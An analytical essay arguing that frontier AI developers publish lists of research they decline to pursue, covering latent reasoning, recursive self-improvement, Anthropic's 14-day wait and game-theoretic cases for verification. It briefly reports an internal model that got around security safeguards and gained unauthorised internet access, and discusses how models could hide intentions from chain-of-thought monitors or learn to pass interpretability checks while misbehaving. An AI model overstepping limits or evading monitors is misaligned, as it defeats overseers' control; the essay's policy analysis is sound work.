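# Publishing what AI developers decline to research: the case, the precedents and the means of checking

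## What is a negative research agenda?

A negative research agenda is a public list of research directions that an organisation has decided not to pursue, with its reasons and the conditions on each decision. In artificial intelligence, the organisations that matter most are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They already publish ordinary, positive research agendas. Anthropic (2026), for instance, announced that its Anthropic Institute would study how AI spreads through the economy, what threats it creates, how AI systems behave in real-world use, and how far AI now drives AI research. A companion negative agenda would list work the company could do and has considered, but will not pursue.

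Each decision on a negative research agenda is an abstention, meaning that the organisation does not carry out that line of research at all. Each item is an entry, and a full one would give the direction, its boundaries, any exceptions, the reason and the terms for changing it. A workable entry covers a direction wider than a single experiment or paper but much narrower than a field. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a paper on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse, points out that researchers can miss a danger that appears only after someone improves a method or applies it to a new problem. Its example is image generation, which later proved useful for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. It also warns against judging "AI" as a whole, since a lie detector and a robotic soldier carry different risks.

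"Negative research agenda" is not an established term. No frontier developer appears to publish a full list of the research it declines to do, and nobody appears to have proposed such a list under this name. The idea combines existing partial practices with related proposals.

The closest proposal to a negative research agenda is Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). Redwood, an AI safety research group, asks companies to publish a policy on model designs that let a system reason without leaving readable text, to explain how they trade performance against readability, and to let outside evaluators verify what they report. The request also covers internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. A company could do all of this and still build such designs, so the proposal asks for disclosure rather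 than abstention. An older forum post, *AI companies' commitments*, recommends more generally that a developer that identifies a good action should announce it, demonstrate it where relevant, and distinguish plans from binding commitments.

Other writers would have governments draw up the list. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have an international body sort restricted AI research into controlled and prohibited work, and would require each state to prevent prohibited work within its borders. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses nearly the same division, with monitoring for controlled research and a ban on prohibited research. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a different approach, in which everyone can see all AI research first and people then discuss what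 to ban. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's term "capability restraint" for the broader capacity to stop, inhibit and steer AI development. A negative research agenda is a small way to exercise that capacity, and one company can adopt it alone, without a treaty.

### The kinds of research at stake

Most candidates for an entry are dual-use research, meaning research whose results can be used for both good and harm. Finding flaws in software is a clear example. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers. Such findings can help defenders repair the software, but they can also help attackers break in. A company that gives up a dual-use direction also gives up its benefits, so it will want a better reason than the possibility of misuse.

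Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, in repeated rounds. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". Progress towards that point is gradual. By the same account, Anthropic's engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, because they delegate a growing share of the work to AI. An entry on recursive self-improvement is therefore hard to draft, since no single experiment marks where ordinary automation ends. A developer can instead limit time, as Anthropic does with the 14-day wait before it uses its most advanced models to improve future ones, described in Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

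A chain of thought is the text a model writes as it works through a problem. According to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), models need it because they can carry a problem only so far in one step of computation, a limit researchers call depth. To go further, a model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back as input and continues. These notes make models more capable, and because they are in ordinary language, people and other programs can read them and sometimes catch a model planning something it should not. However, the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cautions that reading the notes will miss harms that need no complex reasoning, that very advanced models may learn to hide their intentions, and that developers could easily lose this safeguard entirely through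 their own design choices.

Latent reasoning, also called neuralese, is the design choice that worries people most. A model that uses it carries out extended reasoning in its internal numbers instead of in readable text. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* explains why this could be more efficient. A model that reasons in prose uses computation on filler words such as "the" and "is", and at every step it loses information by reducing a rich internal state to a single token, which is a word or fragment of a word. Passing the internal state forward directly would avoid that loss, but it would also remove the text that overseers now read.

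### Abstention and what it resembles

Latent reasoning is a good test case for distinguishing an abstention from five other things a company might announce in a similar tone. The table uses invented statements from an invented company, Larkspur.

| Kind of statement | What Larkspur announces | Does Larkspur do the research? |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | "We will not train any general-purpose model to do extended latent reasoning." | No |
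| Non-publication | "We have trained a latent-reasoning model and will keep the method secret." | Yes |
| Ban on a use | "Customers may not use our models to develop latent-reasoning systems." | Unknown |
| Non-release | "We have built a latent-reasoning model, and only our own staff will use it." | Yes |
| Conditional safety framework | "If a latent-reasoning model can evade our monitors, we will not deploy it until the monitors improve." | Probably |
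| Dropped research | "We worked on latent reasoning for a year and stopped because it cost too much." | Not any more |

Non-publication addresses information hazards, the risks that arise from spreading true information. It slows imitators, but Larkspur still has the model and the method, and either may leak. A ban on certain uses restricts customers but not the company's own research, so Larkspur could forbid customers to build latent-reasoning systems while building one itself.

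Non-release is the practice the public is most likely to mistake for abstention, because it makes headlines. OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models altogether on 30 November 2026. Each decision was about who could use a model, but a model can do damage without a public release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains that thieves may steal a model, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue goals that nobody intended while it works inside the company. METR adds that training is much harder to reverse than deployment. A company can switch off public access, but the trained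 model could still be stolen.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report, drawn from more than two dozen sources, of debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The options debated range from keeping future frontier models for internal use to not training new ones at all. Only a decision not to train them would be an abstention, since keeping them for internal use would be non-release.

Conditional safety frameworks are harder to distinguish from a negative research agenda, since they too are promises about future conduct. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published such policies. The policies in the original 2024 study all rely on capability thresholds, under which a company will take certain precautions if a model can help substantially with, say, a biological weapon. Such thresholds ordinarily apply once there is a model to test, so the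 company does the research first and decides what to do after examining the result.

The forum exchange *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* debates whether that order of events is a weakness. The opening post proposes a commitment about outcomes. Developers would use a model internally only if, after serious efforts to draw out its abilities, it still could not complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. A company could then choose any design as long as its monitoring kept up. A reply argues instead for a commitment about architecture, "do not train neuralese models", which is an abstention. It says that once the model exists, people have put great effort into it and have strong reasons to ship it, the test results will be open to dispute, and going back to an older design means repeating an extremely expensive training run. The other side answers that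 it is easier to stop a new technique with clear evidence that it does harm.

Both points have force, and which approach is better depends on when warning signs would appear. If they show up in small, cheap experiments, the outcome test is better because it does not forbid something that may turn out harmless. If they show up only after a company has built several generations of models on the new design, which is the concern raised in the reply, only an abstention takes effect early enough. Nobody in the exchange has evidence that settles when the signs would appear.

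Outsiders usually don't know why research was dropped, so they can't easily tell whether it was judged dangerous or set aside for another reason. *Some Very Important Things (That I Won't Be Working On This Year)*, by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, is not a list of dangerous subjects, though it could be mistaken for a personal negative agenda. Brundage says more people should give one of the items, the European Union's AI Act, their full attention, while someone who avoids a subject because it is dangerous hopes others will avoid it too. Falling computing costs can also make a project that a company shelved as too expensive attractive again, but if they make a dangerous result cheaper to reach, they strengthen the case for staying away.

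### Why ordinary transparency leaves abstentions out

Frontier developers publish papers about their work and issue system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the tests it went through. Some also issue risk reports, which assess the dangers of their models more broadly. All of these documents describe something that exists. Anthropic, for example, promises to assess the behaviour of its models systematically and to put the findings in its system cards or Risk Reports. A decision never to train a certain kind of model produces no model to assess and no findings to report, so it won't appear in these documents unless someone chooses to disclose it.

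Outsiders can try to infer what a company declines to research from what it publishes. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) did this for safety research by sorting 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. A count like theirs shows which topics have many papers and which have few, but not why. The company may have judged a topic dangerous, found it dull or failed at it, or it may be working on it in secret.

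The same ambiguity arises in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), which presents a method for finding coherent research ideas that a field's own researchers would be unlikely to think of. The method cannot distinguish ideas a community has overlooked from those it avoids for ethical or safety reasons. The paper therefore limits the method to literatures where recombining published ideas carries little risk, and calls for a dedicated safety analysis before anyone extends it to dual-use fields.

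Companies also have motives for silence unrelated to danger. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Stella Biderman on the precaution of removing hazardous material from a model's training text. Biderman says that the large companies could afford to do this, "and who knows if they do it". The companies keep their training methods private because they fear competitors and copyright claims. If a company keeps quiet about a precaution that would earn it credit, its silence about a line of research is very weak evidence of anything.

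### Three questions for any such list

Readers of a published abstention have reason to ask whether publishing it does good, whether it is true and whether it will last. A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. A company might abstain sincerely for a decade and still do harm by announcing it, if the announcement alerts a less careful rival to a promising technique. It might also set a good example with a false statement.

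The dispute over OpenAI's Astra model in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to check whether a developer's claim about its research is true. An anonymous source told *The Information*, a technology news outlet, that Astra used "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, a model from 2023. Hashim reads this as an argument that Astra must still write out much of its reasoning. But as *What is neuralese?* observed at the time, people outside the company had no direct evidence for Pachocki's claim. An abstention would be harder to check than this claim about one measurable property of an existing model, because it covers every project in a company, including those that outsiders have never heard of.

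A developer's commitment to abstain may not last. Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the company softened that language in February 2026. Competition is the obvious pressure on such commitments. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies wrote that every company faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. A developer can allow for this with a conditional abstention, which holds only while a stated condition is met, such as rivals abstaining too. That promise is easier to keep, but it lapses if the rivals stop abstaining, and the developer needs some way of knowing whether they have.

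## What have AI developers already said they will not do?

AI developers have announced limits on their own conduct since at least 2018, but hardly any apply to research. Most restrict what a company sells, publishes or lets its customers do.

### Google's list of applications

In early 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. That June, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published AI principles with a section headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Google promised not to design or deploy AI in four areas: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

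This list came close to a negative research agenda in form, since it was public, itemised and published under the chief executive's name. But it covered applications, not general research. An engineer could improve image recognition without breaching it, even if a weapons maker later adopted the method. The items also gave Google considerable discretion. Under the first, Google could pursue a risky technology if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the harm. The weapons item depended on a system's main purpose, and Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

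Google judged its own compliance. It announced an outside advisory council in March 2019 and dissolved it just over a week later, after employees objected to one of its members.

In February 2025 Google removed the whole section. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, defended the new principles in a blog post, citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. In the new text Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer mentions weapons or surveillance. Google did not explain which projects the old list had ruled out, so outsiders can't tell whether the deletion changed the company's work or only its public position. They can at least see that Google withdrew a promise, because the earlier wording was on record.

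### Doing the work and keeping it private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI, announced in November 2018 that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them. MIRI feared that ideas for making advanced AI safer might also help other people build it sooner. It also wanted its researchers to be able to think without having to ask whether each idea was safe to share. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported disappointing progress on the main work it had kept private, but outsiders learned little about what that work had been.

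Anthropic followed a milder version of this policy in its early years. In a 2023 statement on safety, it said it generally did not publish research aimed at making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It also trained the first version of Claude in 2022 and kept it for safety research before releasing it the next year.

Both are cases of non-publication, and a developer can withhold publications while pursuing an ambitious programme. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, cites a leaked 2023 investor presentation in its statement *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). In the presentation, Anthropic offered investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching" at about the time it was explaining why it published so little.

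### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies barred customers from using its models for weapons development or for "military and warfare". That month the company rewrote the policies, dropping the ban on "military and warfare" but keeping a rule against using its services to develop weapons or harm people. After journalists noticed the change, OpenAI said it had wanted simpler rules and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency to secure open-source software. In June 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

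The rule applied to OpenAI's customers, not its researchers, and OpenAI enforced it at its discretion. Yet reports of the change often treated it as OpenAI abandoning a promise about its own conduct.

### Microsoft AI and machines that seem conscious

In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, published an essay urging developers not to build AI that seems conscious. He argued that a developer could produce a convincing imitation of consciousness with techniques that already existed or soon would, by combining fluent language with a long memory, an apparent personality and claims to have feelings. He expected people to become attached to such a system even if it felt nothing, and some to campaign for its rights. He wanted AI to always present itself as AI, and wrote that Microsoft's team was developing guardrails for its products' personalities.

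This is mainly a statement about product design, and it is hard to apply. A chatbot needs some memory and personality to be useful, and the essay did not define how much is too much. It also gave outsiders no way to check.

Suleyman spoke more directly about research in a television interview that November, saying that people should not work on whether AI is conscious. His reason was that only biological beings can be conscious, which would make the work pointless. Researchers who reject that premise have no reason to stop, whereas declining to do research because it is dangerous could persuade people who disagree about the underlying science.

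### A promise in a forum thread

Goodfire, a much smaller company, made a more direct promise about research. It works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and in February 2026 it published Thomas McGrath's essay *Intentionally Designing the Future of AI*. In a forum exchange that year, critics objected to the company's interest in using interpretability during training. Interpretability can be used to check whether a model is misbehaving, but if developers train a model until the check finds no problems, the model may learn to pass the check while still misbehaving.

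A Goodfire representative, apparently McGrath, the chief scientist, gave two assurances. The representative would endorse the technique in something as risky as a frontier training run only if Goodfire had a strong solution to this problem. The representative also committed to "not working on self-improving superintelligence", and was surprised to have to make that commitment.

A critic said the leading AI companies had openly stated that they meant to build self-improving superintelligence within two or three years, and asked the representative whether Goodfire would refuse to serve them. The representative thought they were unlikely customers, because there are so few of them that each would want an exclusive deal, and each could copy the technique and drop Goodfire. But the representative would not rule them out, because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, which seemed almost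 certainly harmless. The representative added that a technique that did make models safer would be worthless unless the companies building the most dangerous models used it. The critic answered that the most likely route was for a frontier developer to buy Goodfire.

Goodfire's promise does commit it to abstain from research, but it leaves a large gap, because the company could keep the promise and still supply, or become part of, a developer that does that research. The promise also does not define self-improving superintelligence, and it appears only in a forum comment, where few investors or future employees are likely to find it.

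### Anthropic's 14-day wait

The most precise statement so far came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026). He announced that whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Unlike the earlier statements, this one specifies an activity, the event that starts the wait and the length of the wait.

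Even so, the restriction is narrow. It covers only the newest model, so Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous one to automate their work. Parekh notes that safety and security staff can use the new model immediately. On the third day of the wait, an engineer could ask it to look for security holes in a computing cluster, but not to speed up the training code that runs there. Some jobs would be hard to classify, because software that runs safety tests faster may also run capability tests faster. Amodei called the wait an experiment that may grow longer (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

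Amodei chose a time limit because recursive self-improvement covers a broad range of activities. At one end is work AI companies have done for years, such as using models to make the arithmetic on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data. At the other end is fully autonomous self-improvement, which Amodei calls "full RSI" and considers dangerous for any company to attempt. The simplest abstention would be a promise never to attempt full RSI, whereas a waiting period slows everything between the two ends, including work that is already routine.

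Amodei recommended that the law require the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days at first, and that a government agency have the power to lengthen the wait substantially. Even 60 days is more than four times as long as Anthropic's own wait. But the proposed law would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", while Anthropic's wait applies to every model that advances the frontier, so a modest improvement might trigger only Anthropic's.

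On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training, the first stage of building a model, from November to January for its next generation of models. The company would use the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

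Anthropic is delaying one training run without giving up any line of research. The delay is easily confused with the company's separate pause on releasing new frontier models, which is to last until its systems for detecting misuse improve. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to public release. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI had also held back training in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

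### Is there anything yet to slow down?

Results from RSI Bench, a new test built by Scale AI, suggest that Amodei's warning may be early. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊呼吁限制AI递归式自我改进* (2026), a Chinese news report based on an article in Wired, describes the results. Models start with a working baseline for tasks in ten areas of AI development, such as designing a model's architecture or choosing its training data, and try to improve on it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra improved the baselines by 29.7% overall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 27.4% and Grok 4.7 by only 4.7%. All the models struggled with pre-training. They also tended to take shortcuts and to give up on problems where an experienced researcher would keep trying.

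The evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the difference to help from AI. Constantin notes that Anthropic had said, weeks before Amodei's essay, that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

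The two findings are compatible because models can make human researchers much faster without being able to run the research alone. So the wait already restricts a real ability, and Anthropic adopted it before the most dangerous form of self-improvement had arrived. That is the right time for a precaution, because a company gives up less by restricting an ability that is still weak.

### How much time the wait buys

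In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström makes a deliberately simple estimate. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude will bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. If no progress of any kind happened during each 14-day wait, the six waits would gain 84 days in total.

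Researchers would still make progress during the wait, however, using the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock (2026) account for this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. They find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. In an essay in September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these figures, even the shortest wait he wants in law, 60 days, would provide about four months.

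In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) forecasts that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay to pre-training would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group suspects that this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during those weeks, so the postponed run can begin with better methods.

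These estimates are medians from wide ranges, and they describe a process that has never happened. Both sets rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. The comparison between the two delays is probably more reliable than the exact numbers. The two-week wait would slow progress more than the six-week delay, which attracted most of the headlines. That assumes Anthropic repeats the wait for every new model, and so far the company has promised only an experiment.

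### The critics and Amodei's reasons

Amodei thinks a longer wait of 60 to 90 days would be right for everyone, but he will not impose it on Anthropic while its rivals remain free to continue. Häggström objects above all to this condition. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic has in effect made a short abstention without conditions and left a longer one dependent on legislation.

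The Future of Life Institute published its criticism of Anthropic on 18 November, twelve days before Amodei announced the wait. Its chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's executives of warning in public that self-improving AI could cause extinction while telling prospective investors that it gave the company a competitive advantage. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, called on Anthropic to stop the drive for recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for laws that would make its competitors stop too. A 14-day wait falls well short of that, since Anthropic can use the new model for the same research afterwards. The institute also cited Anthropic's retreat from its earlier promise to pause unsafe development, which is a reason to doubt a new voluntary promise. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began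 trading, to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

Amodei argues for a small step partly because of competition. Only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds a year, so Amodei considers even six weeks a substantial concession, ABC News reports. Amodei believes that stopping altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and the world would lose its benefits, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is also a conditional abstention, but a very loose one, since Anthropic alone decides when the condition is met.

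The other part of the case is a strategy that Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and some job candidates choose the company because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the employers they turned down why, and says that after a few such conversations, those employers become much more interested in the practice. A 14-day wait could spread this way before any law required it. Amodei also argues, according to Reuters, that even a limited delay prevents a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately.

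Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruitment effect is real but doubts that the strategy is worthwhile overall. To set an example from the front, Anthropic has to stay there, which pushes its rivals to move faster as well as to behave better. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can set an example without leading. The second concession weakens the argument for keeping the restriction so short, because Anthropic could lose some of its lead and still have influence.

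Rivals have had only days to respond. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's leaders published an essay that proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become, Lotz reports. These are proposals for common rules rather than a matching wait. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini model. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News, though the stock had been trading for less than two weeks and could have risen for many reasons. Lifland wants a much longer wait but welcomes this one as practice in a technique that the industry may need later.

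### Which statements are research abstentions?

Only Goodfire's commitment is a plain promise not to do certain research, and Goodfire is not a frontier developer. Anthropic's waiting period restricts research, but only for two weeks at a time and with one model. Google's list and Microsoft AI's statements restrict some kinds of development but not the underlying research.

| Statement | What it restricts | Main exception or gap | Outside check | What became of it | Research abstention? |
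|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's list, 2018 | Designing and deploying AI in four areas | Other military work; benefits that outweigh harm | Advisory council, soon dissolved | Google deleted it in February 2025 | In part |
| MIRI's secrecy policy, 2018 | Publication | Case-by-case release | None announced | MIRI reported disappointing progress in 2020 | No |
| Anthropic's early reticence | Publication and, for a time, release | The company's discretion | None announced | Anthropic released Claude in 2023 | No |
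| OpenAI's military ban, to 2024 | Use by customers | OpenAI's own work | None announced | OpenAI dropped it in January 2024 | No |
| Microsoft AI on seeming consciousness, 2025 | Product design | No clear threshold | None announced | Suleyman extended it to research on AI consciousness | In part |
| Goodfire on superintelligence, 2026 | The company's own research | Work by customers or a future owner | None announced | It remains a forum comment | Yes |
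| Anthropic's 14-day wait, 2026 | Using the newest model for capability research | Older models; safety and security work | Embedded evaluators work inside the company | The experiment has just begun | In part, and briefly |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay, 2026 | The start of one training run | Other research continues | Embedded evaluators work inside the company | It runs until January at the earliest | No |

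## Why publish what will not be studied?

A developer that avoids a line of research prevents whatever harm its own work might have done, even if it tells no one. Announcing the decision is worthwhile only if it changes what others do. Rivals might stop pursuing the same research, or feel obliged to make the same promise. Governments might take the risk more seriously. Employees might object if managers change course, and journalists might notice if the promise disappears from a website. The effect on rivals matters most, because a danger that one company avoids creating may still come from another.

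### Persuading a rival not to race

Suppose that Larkspur and a second invented company, Juniper, are each deciding whether to research latent reasoning. Both would prefer that neither did, because they could then keep reading their models' chains of thought. But each fears falling behind if it alone abstains. The table shows how many points each outcome is worth to each company, with Larkspur's score first.

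| | Juniper abstains | Juniper pursues |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkspur abstains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Larkspur pursues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability, in Larkspur's opinion, that Juniper will abstain. If Larkspur abstains, it expects 4*p* points. If it pursues the research, it expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* points. Abstaining is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is at least 2/3.

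If Larkspur thinks the odds are even, it will therefore go ahead, since pursuing is worth 2.5 points and abstaining only 2. Juniper reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 points although both wanted 4. If something raised Larkspur's confidence to 75%, abstaining would be worth 3 points and pursuing 2.75, so Larkspur would abstain even though its values hadn't changed.

Mistaken beliefs about rivals have driven real races. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, quote Einstein as later saying that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

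A public statement can also help companies know that they trust each other, which a private assurance cannot do. Larkspur has to trust Juniper not to pursue the research, and Juniper has to know that Larkspur trusts it. Otherwise Juniper will expect Larkspur to pursue the research, and Juniper will pursue it too. An announcement that each company knows the other has read helps with both. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that it helped establish common knowledge that companies may need ways to coordinate.

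If the lone pursuer's payoff is 5 instead of 3, pursuing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every probability from 0 to 1. Larkspur does better by going ahead even if it is certain that Juniper will abstain, so disclosure alone cannot help. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* finds the same structure in the usual case for racing but disputes the payoffs. It argues that people overestimate the gains from racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

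The same paper cautions against relying on anything but the order of such payoffs. The order determines whether any level of trust could be enough, but the figure of 2/3 depends on their sizes. If the lone pursuer got 3.5 points, Larkspur would need to be 80% sure of Juniper.

Publishing an abstention can therefore persuade rivals only where a company would rather not pursue the research alone. Latent reasoning may qualify, if developers fear losing oversight of their own models more than they value the extra efficiency. A method that only made training much cheaper probably would not. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats responsible development as a collective action problem, in which everyone gains from restraint but competition discourages it, and identifies five factors that favour cooperation. These correspond to a company's belief about what its rivals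 will do and the four payoffs in this game. An announcement directly affects only the belief.

Changing the payoffs requires a bargain or a penalty. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement because both sides do better by keeping it. But when the rewards of being first are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is within a certain range.

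### Why a bare promise may change nobody's mind

Juniper gives up nothing by stating that it will abstain. Economists call such messages cheap talk, and the classic analysis is Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which a sender knows the truth and a receiver must act on the sender's word. In the paper's best-known example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, and the sender always wants the receiver to act as though it were higher by some fixed amount. If that amount is 1/4 or more, the receiver learns nothing from any message. If it is smaller, the sender can convey a rough range, such as "low" or "high", but can convey the exact figure only if the two want the same thing.

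Larkspur and Juniper both want mutual restraint, but Juniper's announcement that it will abstain gives Larkspur no reason to move from even odds. Even if Juniper secretly intends to pursue the research, it wants Larkspur to abstain, because it will get 3 points if Larkspur abstains and 2 if Larkspur doesn't. Juniper would therefore announce an abstention whatever it planned to do. Robert Aumann made this argument about games of this type in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990).

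Real people are more trusting than that. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), Gary Charness tested Aumann's argument in the laboratory and found that players who sent a message before choosing usually kept to it and reached the better outcome. This suggests that even bare statements between developers could help, but the evidence is limited because the players were competing for small sums, while a frontier developer may have billions of dollars at stake.

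A promise is more believable when whoever makes it visibly gives up something that a liar would not. Amodei appeals to sacrifices of this kind when he writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Idle data centres would be evidence of this that is hard to fake. Abstaining from one research direction is much less conspicuous, because outsiders cannot see the profits the company gave up.

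### What an imperfect check adds

A check can change beliefs when a promise cannot, even if the check misses many violations. Suppose Larkspur thinks Juniper is equally likely to be abstaining or violating its promise, and an outside evaluator then examines Juniper. The evaluator catches half of all violators and never accuses an innocent company. Out of 100 companies like Juniper, all 50 that are abstaining pass, as do 25 of the 50 that are violating their promise. Of the 75 that pass, 50 are abstaining, so a clean result raises Larkspur's confidence that Juniper is abstaining from 1/2 to 2/3, exactly the threshold in the original game.

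If Larkspur starts out only 25% confident, the evaluator has to catch five violators in six for a clean result to reach the same threshold. False alarms also make a clean result less informative. If one innocent company in ten fails the check, a clean result raises Larkspur's confidence from 50% to only 64%, just short of what it needs. A second clean result from the original evaluator would raise 2/3 to 80%, but only if the second check could catch what the first one missed. Looking in the same places again would add little. Juniper needs evidence about Larkspur as well, so both companies have to allow checks.

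In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked how AI developers could make claims that other people can test, and how a developer could know that its competitors were following best practices instead of cutting corners. They warn that claims nobody can verify may worsen a "race to the bottom" on safety. They describe the same problem in arms control, where states that cannot see what others are doing may assume the others are cheating, and cheat first. They say arms control is more likely to succeed when the line between permitted and prohibited weapons is clear, a weapon's military value does not outweigh its horror, states can tell whether others comply, and few states have to agree. There are few frontier AI developers, which helps, but it is seldom clear exactly which work a research direction includes.

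Wording matters because companies can break a promise without meaning to. A METR staff member writes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that many developers say they mean to avoid "too much training pressure" on their models' chains of thought, and that multiple companies have reported training on them by accident. It is encouraging that the companies disclosed the accidents, but an evaluator could not give a clear pass or fail on "too much". Larkspur has to allow for carelessness as well as dishonesty in its estimate of Juniper.

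### When silence starts to count

Once companies can prove that they abstain, those that say nothing may come under suspicion. In 1981, Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) explained why, using the example of sellers who can prove how good their products are.

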